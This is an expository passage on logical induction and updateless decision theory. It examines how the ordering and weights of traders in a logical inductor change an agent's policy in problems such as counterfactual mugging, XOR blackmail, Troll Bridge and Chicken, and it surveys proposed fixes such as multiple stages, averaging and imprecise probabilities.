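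The agent calculates expected gains from the prices of sentences about itself. Suppose on day f(n) the price of "the agent uses policy 3" is 20 cents, and the price of "the agent uses policy 3 and gains $50" is 15 cents. The agent estimates a 75% chance (0.15/0.20) of gaining $50 if it uses policy 3.

These ratios can be badly wrong for a policy that the agent never uses. Suppose the agent can take $5 or $10, and traders with large weights bet that taking the $10 leads to a loss. The agent takes the $5 every time, so the bets about the $10 are never settled. Demski therefore has the agent explore by using a randomly picked policy on rare occasions. The early market can't predict these occasions, because they depend on sentences whose truth depends on their own early prices. Sooner or later the agent takes the $10, the traders who bet on a loss lose money, and the agent learns to take the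 $10.

The set of policies has to grow with n to eventually include the best one, but it mustn't grow too fast. Suppose there are 1,000 policies worth $10 each, and the market's estimate for each is equally likely to be $5 too high or $5 too low. The highest estimate will almost certainly be $15, so the agent will choose an overvalued policy. A trader can profit by betting that the top-ranked policies are worth less than their estimates, which corrects the error if the trader has time to go through them all. Demski thinks some rate of growth is slow enough for this but doesn't work it out. The error may go uncorrected before that trader's start day.

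### A deal that depends on the order of two traders

The predictor's deal about a digit of π comes from *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009). In that version, a predictor named Omega offers $10,000 instead of $300, and the deal depends on the 10,000th digit. People call this problem counterfactual mugging with a logical coin because a mathematical fact replaces the coin toss in an older problem.

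*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* considers an agent that must settle its answer before it can calculate the digit. In effect, the agent accepts or refuses a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Demski's agent chooses on day f(n). He concludes that it converges to accepting the bet, as long as the digit is too hard for the market to compute by that day.

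Before the prices have converged, the order of the traders can change the answer. Let φ be the sentence "the digit is even", and suppose that only traders A and B from the two-trader market trade it. The balance price of φ is 0.633 if A is first on the list and 0.367 if B is first. Now reduce the prize to $150. At a price of p, the policy of paying is worth

150(1 − p) − 100p = 150 − 250p

dollars, so the agent pays only if p is below 0.6. With A first, paying is worth about −$8 and the agent refuses. With B first, it is worth about $58 and the agent pays. By day n the market may have computed the digit and priced φ at almost exactly $1 under both orders, but one agent will still hand over the $100 and the other will not.

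If about half of all such digits are even, an agent gains an average of $25 per deal by paying. The agent whose list begins with A gives up about $2,500 per hundred deals while it keeps its policy.

A larger prize can make the order irrelevant. With a $10,000 prize, paying is worth 10,000 − 10,100p dollars, so it is better than refusing at any price below 0.99, and both agents pay. If the prize is small enough, both refuse.

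| Prize | Agent pays if the price is below | Value of paying, A first | Value of paying, B first | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.333 | −$45 | −$5 | Both refuse |
| $150 | 0.6 | −$8 | $58 | A first refuses, B first pays |
| $300 | 0.75 | $47 | $153 | Both pay |
| $10,000 | 0.990 | $3,603 | $6,297 | Both pay |

The order of A and B determines the policy for any prize between about $58 and $173. A builder who can give A and B any weights can choose the policy for any prize between about $11 and $900, because the balance price can be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. No weighting makes the agent turn down a chance at $10,000.

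These figures use the exact balance price, which MarketMaker doesn't have to find. With the search order used earlier, the price of φ is at most 1/2 until day 5, whichever trader is first, so an agent that chooses its policy before then will pay $100 for a chance at $150 under either order of traders. On day 5 the prices are 2/3 and 1/3, and the policies differ. The search order alone can also determine the policy. When A is first and the agent chooses on day 2, it refuses if the search begins with 9/10 and pays if it begins with 1/4.

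The agent's decision can also depend on how the calculation is written. An agent that looked up the price of "not φ", instead of subtracting the price of φ from 1, would find 0 and refuse under both orders.

One objection to the deal is that it may not be well defined. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been even. In the 2009 post, Omega does this by replacing the calculation of the digit in the agent's program with the opposite answer. A commenter replied that the result depends on how Omega makes this edit, so there is no objective fact about what the agent would have done. The commenter accepted that the answer is definite if Omega only runs the agent's program on the message "the digit is even".

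An agent whose frozen policy is to pay whenever Omega asks gives the same answer under either method. A policy that looks up the price of φ on day n is harder to assess, because Omega then needs a whole market in which the digit is different. Some traders may calculate the digit indirectly, in a way that Omega's edit misses. The prices in the edited market would then depend on how much weight the list gives those traders, so the list could affect Omega's answer as well as the agent's policy.

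### When the agent inherits the choice

An agent inherits the builder's choice of order only if the early prices under the two orders fall on opposite sides of a threshold at which the best policy changes. Even then, the agent doesn't inherit the choice if its policy uses later prices on the point in question.

Suppose the agent wins $100 for correctly answering whether φ is true, and the deductive process settles φ before day n. Always answering "true" is worth about $63 with A first, as is always answering "false" with B first. The agent could also answer "true" if the price of φ on day n is above 50 cents and "false" otherwise. If the early market prices this policy properly, it is worth nearly $100 under both orders, so the agent chooses it whichever trader is first. The two orders lead to different beliefs about φ on day f(n), but those beliefs agree by day n.

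The early market has to expect the later prices to be accurate, and in the long run it does. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's present price for a sentence approaches its present expectation of that sentence's later price. If the price of φ is 0.633 today and the later price will be 0 or 1, the market should come to assign a probability of about 63% to a later price of 1. But the theorem is only about the long run. On a very early day, it may be that no trader that bets on later prices has started yet, and the agent may then choose the cruder policy.

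Later prices don't help the agent in the mugging. An agent that pays only if the price of φ is low on day n in effect refuses, because Omega asks for money only when φ is true and its price is close to $1. To get the prize, the agent must commit to ignoring that price.

In some problems every early price leads to the same policy. Demski discusses XOR blackmail, in which a predictor knows whether a rare disaster has struck the agent and may send a letter demanding money. It sends the letter if exactly one of two things is true: the disaster has struck, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. Suppose the demand is for $1,000, and let d be the early price of "there has been a disaster". An agent that would pay receives the letter only when no disaster has struck, so it pays 1,000(1 − d) dollars on average. An agent that would refuse receives the letter only after a disaster and pays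 nothing. Neither policy changes the chance of a disaster. Paying costs $367 on average if d is 0.633 and $633 if d is 0.367. Refusing is better at any price below $1, so the order of the traders has no effect on the policy.

A frozen policy could also improve on itself. Demski points out that if another program that runs about as fast would do better, the policy could imitate it by looking up the later market's beliefs about what that program would do. He thinks some result of this kind is probably provable. But an agent benefits only if the policy it chose on day f(n) searches for better ones, and a crude early market may not choose such a policy.

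### How early to choose

Demski describes the choice of f as a trade-off. If f grows slowly, the agent chooses its policy before the market has worked out many facts, so it can pay up in more deals like Omega's, but it also relies on cruder beliefs. He writes that to accept the mugging for digits that are easier to compute, "you have to accept crazier possibilities".

Slow functions leave very few traders with any influence. Trader k makes no trades before day k, so a policy chosen on day m reflects only the first m traders on the list.

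| Function f | Traders with a say in problem 1,048,576 (2^20) | Traders with a say in problem 2^64 |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of n | 1,024 | 4.3 billion |
| log₂ n | 20 | 64 |
| log₂ log₂ n | 4 | 6 |

Suppose the market can compute Omega's digit by day 500, and the deal comes up in problem 1,048,576. An agent that uses the square root chooses its policy on day 1,024, when φ already has a price close to $1, and it refuses to pay. An agent that uses log₂ n chooses on day 20 and may well pay, but its probability for φ and its estimates of each policy's payoff come from at most 20 programs, many of which may never trade. An agent that uses log₂ log₂ n relies on four programs and might find that every sentence has a price of 0.

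If f is the base-2 logarithm, trader 1,000 first influences the policy at problem 2^1,000, a number with 302 digits. Moving a good trader from place 1,000 to place 10 would let it influence the policy from problem 1,024 onwards. The builder's ordering therefore matters much more to an agent with a slow f than to someone who reads each day's prices directly.

Some problems need an early choice for reasons unrelated to digits of π. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent may take the first of two boxes or both. A predictor runs the market for a shorter time than the agent can, and puts a large sum in the first box if the price of "the agent takes only the first box" is at least 95 cents. The agent can repeat the predictor's calculation and work out what is in the first box. If it chooses its policy after doing so, it will take both boxes, and the predictor will learn to expect this and leave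 the first box empty. Demski's agent does well here if f(n) is early enough for the predictor to work out which policy the agent chose. An f that grows slowly enough for one predictor may grow too fast for another with less computing time.

In another of his examples, a creator inspects an agent's program and runs it only if it will plant flowers. Planting flowers is somewhat bad for the agent, but never existing would be worse. The agent can see an advantage in planting flowers only if it chooses its policy before it knows that it exists. It may be unable to choose that early if the deductive process has already released facts about it.

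*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* explains why an agent might want to fix its policy before it learns such facts. An agent too weak to calculate Omega's digit should agree to pay, while one that finds the digit as obvious as 1=1 should refuse. But if the weak agent had to program the strong one, it would program it to pay. The post suggests that the strong agent should not calculate certain things and should instead rely on a "logical prior" inherited from its creators. If the creators used LIA, the list of traders would be part of what the agent inherits.

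It is hard to say how early an agent should choose its policy. A commenter on the 2009 post asked whether the agent should still pay if Omega replaced the 10,000th digit of π with 0, which is obviously even. An agent that chooses its policy on day 1 might pay, since the market may not yet have priced even "1+1=2" correctly. In a discussion of his own post, Demski noted that choosing too early could give control of an agent to beings that we don't think exist, while choosing too late could lose the gains from cooperation.

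Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on choosing f. The agent must choose its policy after the market's beliefs have become sensible but before the market learns the fact that the agent should ignore, and there may be no day that meets both conditions. Martín Soto replied that the problem has no general solution. Choosing too early or too late just means choosing when the market has learned too little or too much. To know the right day, a builder must therefore already know which facts the agent should learn, unless she happens to start with the right prior. In LIA, that would mean happening to pick a good list of traders.

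### A fixed day or a later day for each problem

An agent could choose one policy on day 1,000 and use it in every later problem. If its price for φ is bad that day, it will still be relying on that price in problem 1,000,000. No theorem about logical inductors guarantees anything about the prices on day 1,000, because changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether a market meets the logical induction criterion. Running the market for longer first might help, but there is no general way to calculate how long is enough.

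Demski's agent chooses a policy again for each problem, and f(n) grows without limit as n grows. Each policy stays frozen within its own problem, but later problems use later prices, so the limit theorems apply.

Suppose the agent uses f(n) = log₂ n and meets Omega in problems 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. In problem 2^m it chooses its policy on day m, and the deal is about digit number 2^m of π. The sentence "digit number 2^m of π is even" is short enough to write down on day m, because 2^m has only m + 1 binary digits. But calculating the digit by the usual methods takes about 2^m steps or more, too many for a trader that must run in polynomial time. If the digits look random to efficient traders, the result of Garrabrant and colleagues on such patterns implies that the prices of these sentences approach 50 cents.

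This holds for every list of traders. With a prize of $150, an agent pays whenever the price is below 0.6, so the agent whose list begins with A and the agent whose list begins with B both pay in all but finitely many of these deals and can make different choices only in the early ones.

If the prize is exactly $100, the threshold is 0.5, and the two agents' policies might never agree. One market might approach 0.5 from above, so that its agent always refuses, while the other approaches from below, so that its agent always pays. The disagreement would cost them very little, since at a price of 0.501, for example, paying is worth −20 cents.

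Demski warns that f slows convergence, and when f is the logarithm the delay is enormous. In the small market with traders 1 and 20, the prices of true sentences stayed near 90 cents for about 10 million days. An agent that chooses its policies on day log₂ n would still be using prices like these in problem 2^10,000,000, a number with about three million digits. The theorems guarantee that the effect of the starting weights eventually ends, but no agent would run long enough to reach that point.

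One technical difficulty is that on day f(n), the market may not yet trade sentences long enough to mention n. Demski assumes that numbers have short names and that the traders may run in exponential time, so that the market can form good beliefs about longer sentences. The early market may still be uncertain about the exact value of n when it compares policies. He doesn't think this does much harm, because the chosen policy can use the prices of sentences about the true n before it acts.

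Even as f grows, the builder still influences the agent's choice if the best policy depends on an undecidable sentence. If one market's price for the sentence converges to 0.9 and another's to 0.1, agents that use these markets and have a threshold between those prices will choose different policies in every sufficiently late problem. Unlike in the mugging, their disagreement would last, because Omega could never settle a deal about such a sentence by finding a proof.

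### Beliefs that never change

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* considers a stricter kind of freezing, in which an agent never updates its initial probabilities for mathematical statements. The post describes these probabilities as encoding "the creator's arbitrary 'logical degrees of caring'". It asks whether an agent should really keep accepting bargains about worlds where 2+2=5 after calculating that 2+2=4.

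LIA's prices on any given day would work poorly as permanent beliefs, because LIA prices only finitely many sentences above 0. If the market offered those prices forever, a trader could wait for the deductive process to output theorems priced at 0, buy a share of each for nothing, and gain $1 every time. An agent that defers to its past self therefore needs a way to extend its old beliefs to new questions. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* also raises this difficulty.

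The limiting prices have no such gaps, but *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* (2018) proves that a market using these prices every day still fails the logical induction criterion.

The proof uses sentences about an infinite string of bits whose values the axioms don't determine. There are two sentences about the first bit, four about the first two bits, and 2^m about the first m bits. Exactly one sentence in each group is true, so a trader could make money without risk unless the prices in each group added up to $1. At least one of the 1,024 sentences about the first ten bits must therefore cost no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar.

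Suppose a trader goes through all these sentences in turn. Each day it sells the shares it bought the day before and spends $1 on the next sentence. Because the prices never change, it gets its dollar back each time and can never be down by more than $1. When it reaches the cheap sentence about ten bits, it buys at least 1,024 shares, which puts it ahead by at least $1,023 in a world where that sentence is true. With 20 bits, it can be ahead by more than a million dollars. The trader exploits the market because its losses are bounded and its possible gains are not.

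The large gains can all occur in a single world. We can build its string of bits one at a time, always adding the bit whose sentence has the lower price. The price at least halves with each bit, so if this string is the real one, the trader's peaks grow without limit.

The proof also has to work for arithmetic. For this, the post originally used sentences about the consistency of stronger and stronger theories. A commenter noticed that some of these sentences imply others, so some strings of bits don't correspond to any possible world. The commenter suggested using a tree of self-referential sentences instead.

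The result means the criterion restricts how prices move as well as where they end up. The post takes this result as a sign that the criterion is too strong, because the trader gets rich only in a world that no program could describe. It suggests counting a trader's gains only if they are unbounded across a set of worlds with positive probability. It also suggests requiring the trader's wealth to grow towards infinity and stay high, because the trader in the proof is down by $1 most of the time.

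The commenter doubted that the second change would help. A trader could look for sentences where the market's probability that the first n are all true is at most 2^(−n), and spend 2^(−n) dollars betting that they are. It would get at least one share each time and spend at most $1 in total. If all the sentences were true, its wealth would grow without limit and never fall back. The commenter only sketched this argument and did not show how to make the trader's rule continuous.

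Demski has since called the result puzzling but far from damning. He described unpublished work on a weaker criterion that some constant prices can meet. As he remembered the main theorem, for which Sam Eisenstat found most of the proof, any procedure that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one. The constant prices that pass are therefore tailored to a particular deductive process, which he compared to simple foreknowledge. He added that the theorem might need further technical assumptions.

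If he is right, a builder can't use the weaker criterion to justify freezing an ordinary market. Prices that never change can satisfy it only if they already contain the right answers, which a snapshot from day 1,000 doesn't. The result threatens policy selection less, because the market keeps running and a frozen policy can use its later prices. An agent loses the criterion's protection only where its policy ignores those prices, as it must in the mugging.

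### Troll Bridge and the starting weights

Choosing a new policy for each problem doesn't always let an agent recover from a bad start. In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent gets 1 if it crosses a bridge safely and 0.5 if it stays. If the agent crosses only because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

Suppose traders with large weights begin by betting that crossing ends badly. The agent then crosses only when it explores, and the troll blows up the bridge every time. After 1,000 such crossings, the agent has seen 1,000 explosions, and traders that bet on a safe crossing have lost money each time. Exploration corrected the agent that wouldn't take $10, but here it reinforces the mistaken belief that crossing ends badly.

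*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* treats this as a problem of low initial expectations and punished exploration, and considers it less serious than Troll Bridge proper. An agent with a better list of traders might cross at the start, find that the bridge holds, and keep crossing. Demski argues that such an agent would eventually stop too.

He first supposes that the deductive process has released a proof that crossing leads to an explosion. The market would then expect a bad result from crossing, so the agent would cross only when exploring, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Therefore, if there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to an explosion. The agent can follow this reasoning itself. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if X is provable, then X is true" also proves X. So the system proves that crossing leads to an explosion, and from then on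 the agent crosses only when it explores.

A slower f only delays this, because a market that keeps running will eventually find the proof. An agent that chose its policy once, on a fixed day before the market found the proof, could cross forever if its starting weights were good or refuse forever if they were bad. Demski offered the argument as a sketch that he hadn't checked in detail.

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted it. In a comment on Demski's post, he imagined a trader that has 90% of the initial mass and really wants to cross, and asked what happens when it tries. LIA's standard weights give the first trader only half the total, but the proof that LIA works would also allow weights of 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and so on.

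Demski answered that in a version of logical induction where the price of a sentence jumps to $1 once it is proved, the trader would be eliminated as soon as the process proved that crossing is bad. He expected much the same in a version whose prices only move quickly towards $1 after a proof, but granted that the difference might block the argument and that someone should check.

*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) finds that the answer to Christiano's question depends on how the market limits budgets. In standard LIA, Budgeter puts no limit on purchases of a proved sentence, so even a trader with a tiny weight can place an enormous order. A trader with a limited budget can't keep the price down against such an order, even if it started with 90% of the mass. The market will therefore believe a proof that crossing is bad soon after the proof appears, as Demski's argument requires.

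The post then changes the budget rule so that the number of shares a trader can buy or sell in a day depends on how much money it has left, even for proved sentences. It adds an "enforcer", a trader with a large starting budget that bets on safe crossings. The enforcer starts buying when the price of a safe crossing, given that the agent crosses, falls below 51 cents, and it will have spent all its money by the time the price reaches 50.5 cents. Staying put is worth only 0.5, so the agent crosses as long as the enforcer has money. Nearly every crossing is safe, and each share the enforcer bought for about 51 cents then pays $1. The traders betting against it lose money on average and can bankrupt it only through an unlucky run of explosions.

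The post does not prove that the enforcer survives. Its argument relies on a conjecture that a gambler with a much larger bankroll and favourable odds will very probably never fall behind an opponent. It also assumes that news of safe crossings reaches the market at least as quickly as news of explosions. The modified market is not strictly a logical inductor, because a trader that makes rapidly growing bets on proved sentences can exploit it, but the post claims that the market still has all the good properties proved in the 2016 paper.

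If the conjecture is true, a builder of the modified market can determine whether the agent keeps crossing the bridge by setting a single starting budget. In the standard market, a heavy starting weight may only delay when the agent stops. According to the post, the order in which the deductive process releases proofs may matter more in that market. For the choice between $5 and $10, the post suggests that a suitable order of proofs could lead any given logical inductor to settle on either amount.

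## Proposed ways to reduce the dependence

### Running the market for longer

The simplest way to get better prices is to wait and use later ones. *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* gives one measure of how much waiting helps. If a builder reads an ordinary logical inductor's prices only on days 2^(2^n) (days 4, 16, 256, 65,536, about 4.3 billion and so on), even exponential-time traders cannot exploit the prices she reads. Such a trader may take up to about 2^(n^c) steps for the nth reading, where c is any constant.

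To prove this, suppose such a trader exploited the readings and needed 2^(n²) steps for the nth one. An ordinary trader could copy it on the reading days and do nothing on other days. The fifth reading would take the copy 2^25 steps, about 34 million, but it comes on day 4.3 billion, so the copy easily meets a polynomial time limit. The margin grows with later readings. The copy would therefore exploit the original market, which no efficient trader can do.

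The converse is false, because a market can have excellent prices on days 2^(2^n) and meaningless prices on all other days, so its prices may not even converge.

Waiting also gives traders far down the list time to act. The reinvesting trader at place 1,000,000 corrects LIA's prices after at most about 14 million mispricings. It hasn't started by the fourth reading, but it can finish long before the fifth if the process settles sentences quickly.

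If the agent waits, the market may learn facts the agent would have done better to ignore. Suppose Omega offers the $300 deal once for each of the first million digits of π, and the market learns the dth digit on day d. If the agent freezes its policy while it still considers a digit equally likely to be odd or even, it pays and gains $100 on average. If it already knows the digit, it gains nothing, provided Omega bases its prediction on what the agent would have done had its calculation come out even.

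An agent that freezes its policies on day 256 gives up about $26,000 of the possible $100 million. If it freezes them on day 65,536, it gives up $6.6 million, and if it waits until day 4.3 billion, it gives up everything. The trader at place 1,000,000 starts on the day the market learns the last of these digits, so by the time this trader has any influence, the agent can no longer profit from a deal.

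*A failed attempt at Updatelessness using Universal Inductors* describes an agent that chooses its policy using an inductor with no axioms. The attempt fails because not knowing which theory is correct differs from not knowing the results of computations. Even without axioms, a powerful inductor's probabilities already reflect the digits of π.

A builder has no general way to calculate when the prices become sensible. She also can't use the theory to show that the prices don't yet reflect a digit's value on the day she freezes the policy. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory gives no upper limits on what an inductor can do.

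Even the limiting prices may depend heavily on the list of traders. *Universal Inductors* leaves open whether the limits of any two universal inductors are within a constant factor of each other, as any two of Solomonoff's priors are.

### Adding more stages

In a comment on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested adding another stage. Demski's agent uses the prices of day f(n) to choose a policy for day n. Ngo's agent would first use the prices of day f(f(n)) to decide how to choose that policy from the prices of day f(n).

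In the earlier example where f is the square root, Demski's agent chooses its policy on day 1,024, after the market has computed Omega's digit, and refuses to pay. Ngo's agent stops on both day 32 and day 1,024. On day 32, when the digit is still unknown, it can decide to pay Omega, and it can leave its other decisions to the day-1,024 market, which has many more traders.

But only the first 32 traders on the list can influence the inductor's beliefs on day 32. With a $150 prize, and with A and B as the only traders dealing in φ, the agent refuses if A is first and pays if B is first. Without the extra stage, the agent would have known the digit and refused under either order, so for this deal the extra stage adds a dependence on the order.

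Demski had already considered a series of stages in *Predictable Exploration*, partly because of shrewd opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent might cooperate slightly more often than it expects its opponent to, which rewards the opponent for cooperating. A shrewd opponent could still defect now and then until the agent learns to be more generous. An earlier stage could perhaps decide not to learn from such treatment.

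One general reason for deciding early, according to a commenter on that post, is that an agent can always postpone a decision but can never move it to an earlier time. Demski worried about which stage to trust first. The agent has to leave some judgement to early markets "without losing everything to the madness of the early stages". Early markets also can't consider every way of using later prices, so he proposed limiting policies to a few important beliefs, though he didn't know how to specify sensible limits precisely.

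Soto agreed with Ngo that several stages can help in particular cases, and wrote that he and his colleagues had tried some of this in an "Appendix E". He was probably referring to *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, a 2023 technical report by Soto, Demski and Alex Appel listed on Soto's CV. He didn't think more stages would remove the trade-off. Each stage gives the agent another chance to avoid using a fact it should ignore, but it also leaves more to a very early market, which makes worse decisions. The builder still has to choose how fast f grows.

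### Using every calculation

An agent could avoid relying on its early mathematical beliefs. In a discussion of Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a commenter proposed that an agent should be updateless about what it observes but always use its latest calculations. Such an agent would pay Omega if the deal depended on a real coin toss and refuse if it depended on a digit of π it had calculated. The list of traders would then stop mattering for each decidable sentence once the market had corrected that sentence's price.

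The commenter accepted that this agent would lose money on deals about digits but doubted that such deals would be common. If they were, the agent could bind itself in some other way, perhaps by building a second agent that pays.

Following the philosopher W. V. Quine, Soto objected that there is no sharp line between calculation and observation, though he granted that this might not matter in practice. He was more concerned that other agents might keep exploiting the order in which agents learn mathematical facts, particularly when they bargain. An agent that commits in advance to a way of preventing this must do so before it has thought much about anything, so it would again be relying on early beliefs and may choose badly.

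### Averaging over many lists

If no list is better than another, a builder might run LIA with several lists and average the prices. In the market with traders A and B, the two possible orders give balance prices of 0.633 and 0.367, which average to 0.5.

But the average may not be a logical inductor. Sam Eisenstat had asked whether such an average always is one, and *the set of logical inductors is not convex* gave the counterexample outlined earlier in reply. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members.

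In the counterexample, each sentence is true exactly when the first market, P, prices it below 50 cents on a given day. If P kept pricing such sentences at 40 cents, they would all be true, and a trader could buy them and make 60 cents on each. A trader could also profit by selling them if P kept pricing them at 60 cents, because they would all be false. P's prices for these sentences must therefore approach 50 cents.

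The second market, Q, works like LIA but allows slower traders. If P needs f(n) steps to set its prices for day n, traders in Q may take any number of steps polynomial in f(n). Q's list still includes all the ordinary traders, so Q is a logical inductor too. It also includes traders that can run P and infer from its prices which sentences are true.

The average is therefore near 75 cents for true sentences and near 25 cents for false ones. The trader that exploits this average waits for the process to settle each sentence before trading again, so it never has more than one share at risk.

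The average's price for every theorem still goes to $1, and its limiting prices still obey the laws of probability, because the average of two probability distributions is also a probability distribution. But the average can lose the ability to learn patterns before the deductive process releases the proofs, and that ability is the main reason to use a logical inductor before the limit.

The counterexample needs one market to be much more powerful than the other, and two lists of polynomial-time traders may not differ that much. A commenter on the post asks whether averages are safe if the traders in each market can see the other's prices, but nobody in the discussion settles this. According to another comment, the set of limiting prices isn't convex either, because there are uncountably many ways to weight an average of two inductors but only countably many inductors, since a program computes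 each one.

A builder can avoid the problem by averaging the traders instead of the prices. TradingFirm already adds up weighted trades, so she can put both lists into one firm and give each list half the weight. A and B then each have a weight of ½ × ½ + ½ × ¼ = 3/8. The balance price is again 0.5, but this time the proof that LIA works applies.

But the combined firm is just LIA with different weights. If the builder gives two thirds of the weight to the list with A first, the balance price is 0.544 instead. Treating all orders alike would avoid this choice, but it would require giving every trader the same weight. With infinitely many traders, equal positive weights add up to infinity, and the firm's losses are no longer limited.

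Any average of two suitable forecasters is also suitable when the weights are fixed and the traders belong to the restricted class mentioned earlier, which a commenter on the post calls convex. In this case, the suitable forecasters are the minimum points of a convex function. Such a function is shaped like a bowl, so every point between two minimum points is also a minimum point.

LIA's traders don't have this restriction. In the earlier market with a single trader that demands p − 0.5 shares, prices of 0, 0.5 and 1 all pass on every day. The average of 0 and 0.5 is 0.25, but at that price the trader sells a quarter of a share and makes about 6 cents if φ is false, so the price soon fails. Even for convex traders, averaging only helps a builder choose between solutions for the same weights, and she still needs another way to choose the weights.

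### Acting only where the lists agree

An agent could keep a price from each list rather than combine the prices into one number, and act on a conclusion only if every price supports it. Decision theorists have studied agents like this under the name "imprecise probabilities", where a set of probability distributions represents a person's beliefs. The application to lists of traders is new here.

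If the best policy differs between distributions, the agent needs a further rule. A cautious rule is to choose the policy whose lowest expected value across the distributions is highest. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule in 1989. A more permissive rule allows any policy that is best under at least one distribution, so the agent must pick among them in some other way.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy helped develop, also uses worst cases and sets of distributions. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she claimed that it solves, in a completely formal way, a very large class of the problems that led people to invent updateless decision theory.

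Suppose the agent keeps both balance prices from the market with A and B. If Omega's prize is $300, paying is worth $47 with A first and $153 with B first, so the agent pays. If the prize is $150, paying is worth −$8 with A first and $58 with B first. Refusing is worth $0 under both orders, so the agent refuses under the cautious rule. Under the permissive rule it may do either, so it still has to make an arbitrary choice, now between paying and refusing.

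Caution has a cost, since the cautious agent turns down every $150 deal, just as the agent whose list begins with A does.

The result also depends on which lists the agent consults. For example, it could consider every programming language in which the shortest programs for A and B differ by at most a certain number of bits, and weight the two traders by program length.

| Largest difference in length | Balance price of "even" | Prizes on which the lists disagree |
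|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.367 to 0.633 | $58 to $173 |
| 3 bits | 0.189 to 0.811 | $23 to $429 |
| 10 bits | 0.101 to 0.899 | $11 to $892 |

The cautious agent pays only if the prize is above the higher figure. If it considered all logical inductors instead of a limited set of lists, it would never pay, because for any day the agent chooses, some inductor prices "even" at $1 on that day. For the method to be useful, the builder has to decide which lists are reasonable.

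Agreement between lists can also be misleading. With the search order used earlier, an agent that compared the two lists on day 1 would find perfect agreement, but only because both markets tried the price of 0 first. The agent would need to vary the search order as well as the list.

### Choosing the starting point on purpose

Demski told Ngo that it would be better in principle "to find a way to respect human intuitions" about which facts an agent should ignore. Most people who like the idea of paying Omega for the trillionth digit of π would not want to pay for the third, which they already know is a 4. A builder could try to choose the traders and their weights so that the agent ignores roughly the facts that people think it should.

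In LIA, she can do this for a particular sentence by adding a trader. Let φ again be "the digit is even", and suppose the new trader has weight 1 and a $4 budget, and demands 0.5 − p shares. The average of its gain if φ is true and its gain if φ is false is (0.5 − p)² dollars. As with the trader that aimed for 0.9, the squares can add up to at most 3 while φ is unsettled. Until the process releases a proof, the price can therefore differ from 50 cents by 10 cents or more on at most 300 days, even if other traders calculated the digit long before.

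The added trader also reduces the effect of the order. With A first, the balance price on day 2 falls from 0.633 to 0.557, and with B first it rises from 0.367 to 0.443. An agent offered the $150 prize now pays under both orders. The target of 0.5 is obvious for a digit of π, but the twin prime conjecture has no obvious target, so a builder who chose one would be inserting her own opinion.

She would also have to know in advance which sentences to protect. Stuart Armstrong suggested, in a comment on Demski's post, that an agent could look for deals like Omega's at the start and decide immediately how to treat them. Demski replied that an agent's earliest beliefs aren't good enough for it to recognise such deals. He also doubted that all information divides neatly into what an agent should use and what it should ignore. An agent may need to respond to different facts in different ways, which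 is why he has it choose a whole policy.

One standard test for what to ignore is whether the agent's earlier self would have wanted to bind its later self. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* explains that if an early version of an agent can predict that it will regret a later decision, it has a reason to commit to a different one ahead of time. The post acknowledges some remaining confusion about when an agent should defer to its earlier self. In a logical inductor, the earlier self's predictions come from early prices, so the test gives different answers for different lists of traders.

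A human builder could apply the test herself, but her answer would depend on what she knows. For example, she may let the agent refuse deals about the digits of π she has memorised, whether that is six digits or 100. If she tries several lists and keeps the one with the best prices on day 1,000, she has used everything the market learned by that day. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* compares the situation to other cases in which a limited agent directs a more powerful one. The limited agent is in control at first because it designs the other, but it may struggle to keep control.

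Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Soto's post, arguing that an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information because it can learn a fact and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the earlier self must still decide which facts its later actions should depend on. He saw no general rule for deciding this, but thought a solution might exist for the particular beliefs people start with, so he supported Demski's appeal to human intuitions.

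Two builders may also choose their lists of traders deliberately and end up with agents that clash. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Suppose a driver who goes straight gains $10 if the other swerves and loses $100 if they crash, while a driver who swerves gets nothing. An agent expects to gain by committing to go straight if it thinks the other will swerve with a probability above 10/11, or about 91%. If both builders chose lists that put this probability at 95%, both agents commit early and crash. Later prices could have shown the danger, but each agent had already decided to ignore what it learned about the other.

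A comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* (2026) suggests that agents could instead agree to let a shared computation influence all their policies, like a contract. The contract could determine their choices jointly, which might prevent the crash even if their lists differ. But each agent would still have to decide whether to sign, possibly before it could work out what the contract would make it do.

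### Giving early beliefs about every question

The proposals so far assume that the early market has a meaningful price for whatever the agent asks about, but in LIA it often doesn't. UDT1.01, a proposed decision procedure in which an agent may defer to its earlier self, needs a market that can price new questions later without using information gained in the meantime.

Predicting an infinite string of bits is a simpler version of the problem. On day n, LIA will tend to have decent prices for bits near the start and for bits with easily described positions, such as 1,000 or 1,000,000. Its other prices may be worthless. Replacing this table of prices with a program that takes any position and returns a probability would give the earlier LIA a prediction for every bit, including those nobody had asked about.

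The program must not have too much time to run. Suppose the bits are the parities of the digits of π. If the program's time were proportional to the digit's position, or to some power of it, the program might calculate the trillionth digit, and the agent would stop paying Omega. The UDT1.01 proposal is therefore to make the time proportional to the length of the question. A trillion has 13 digits and a quadrillion has 16, so the program would get only slightly more time for the quadrillionth digit than for the trillionth.

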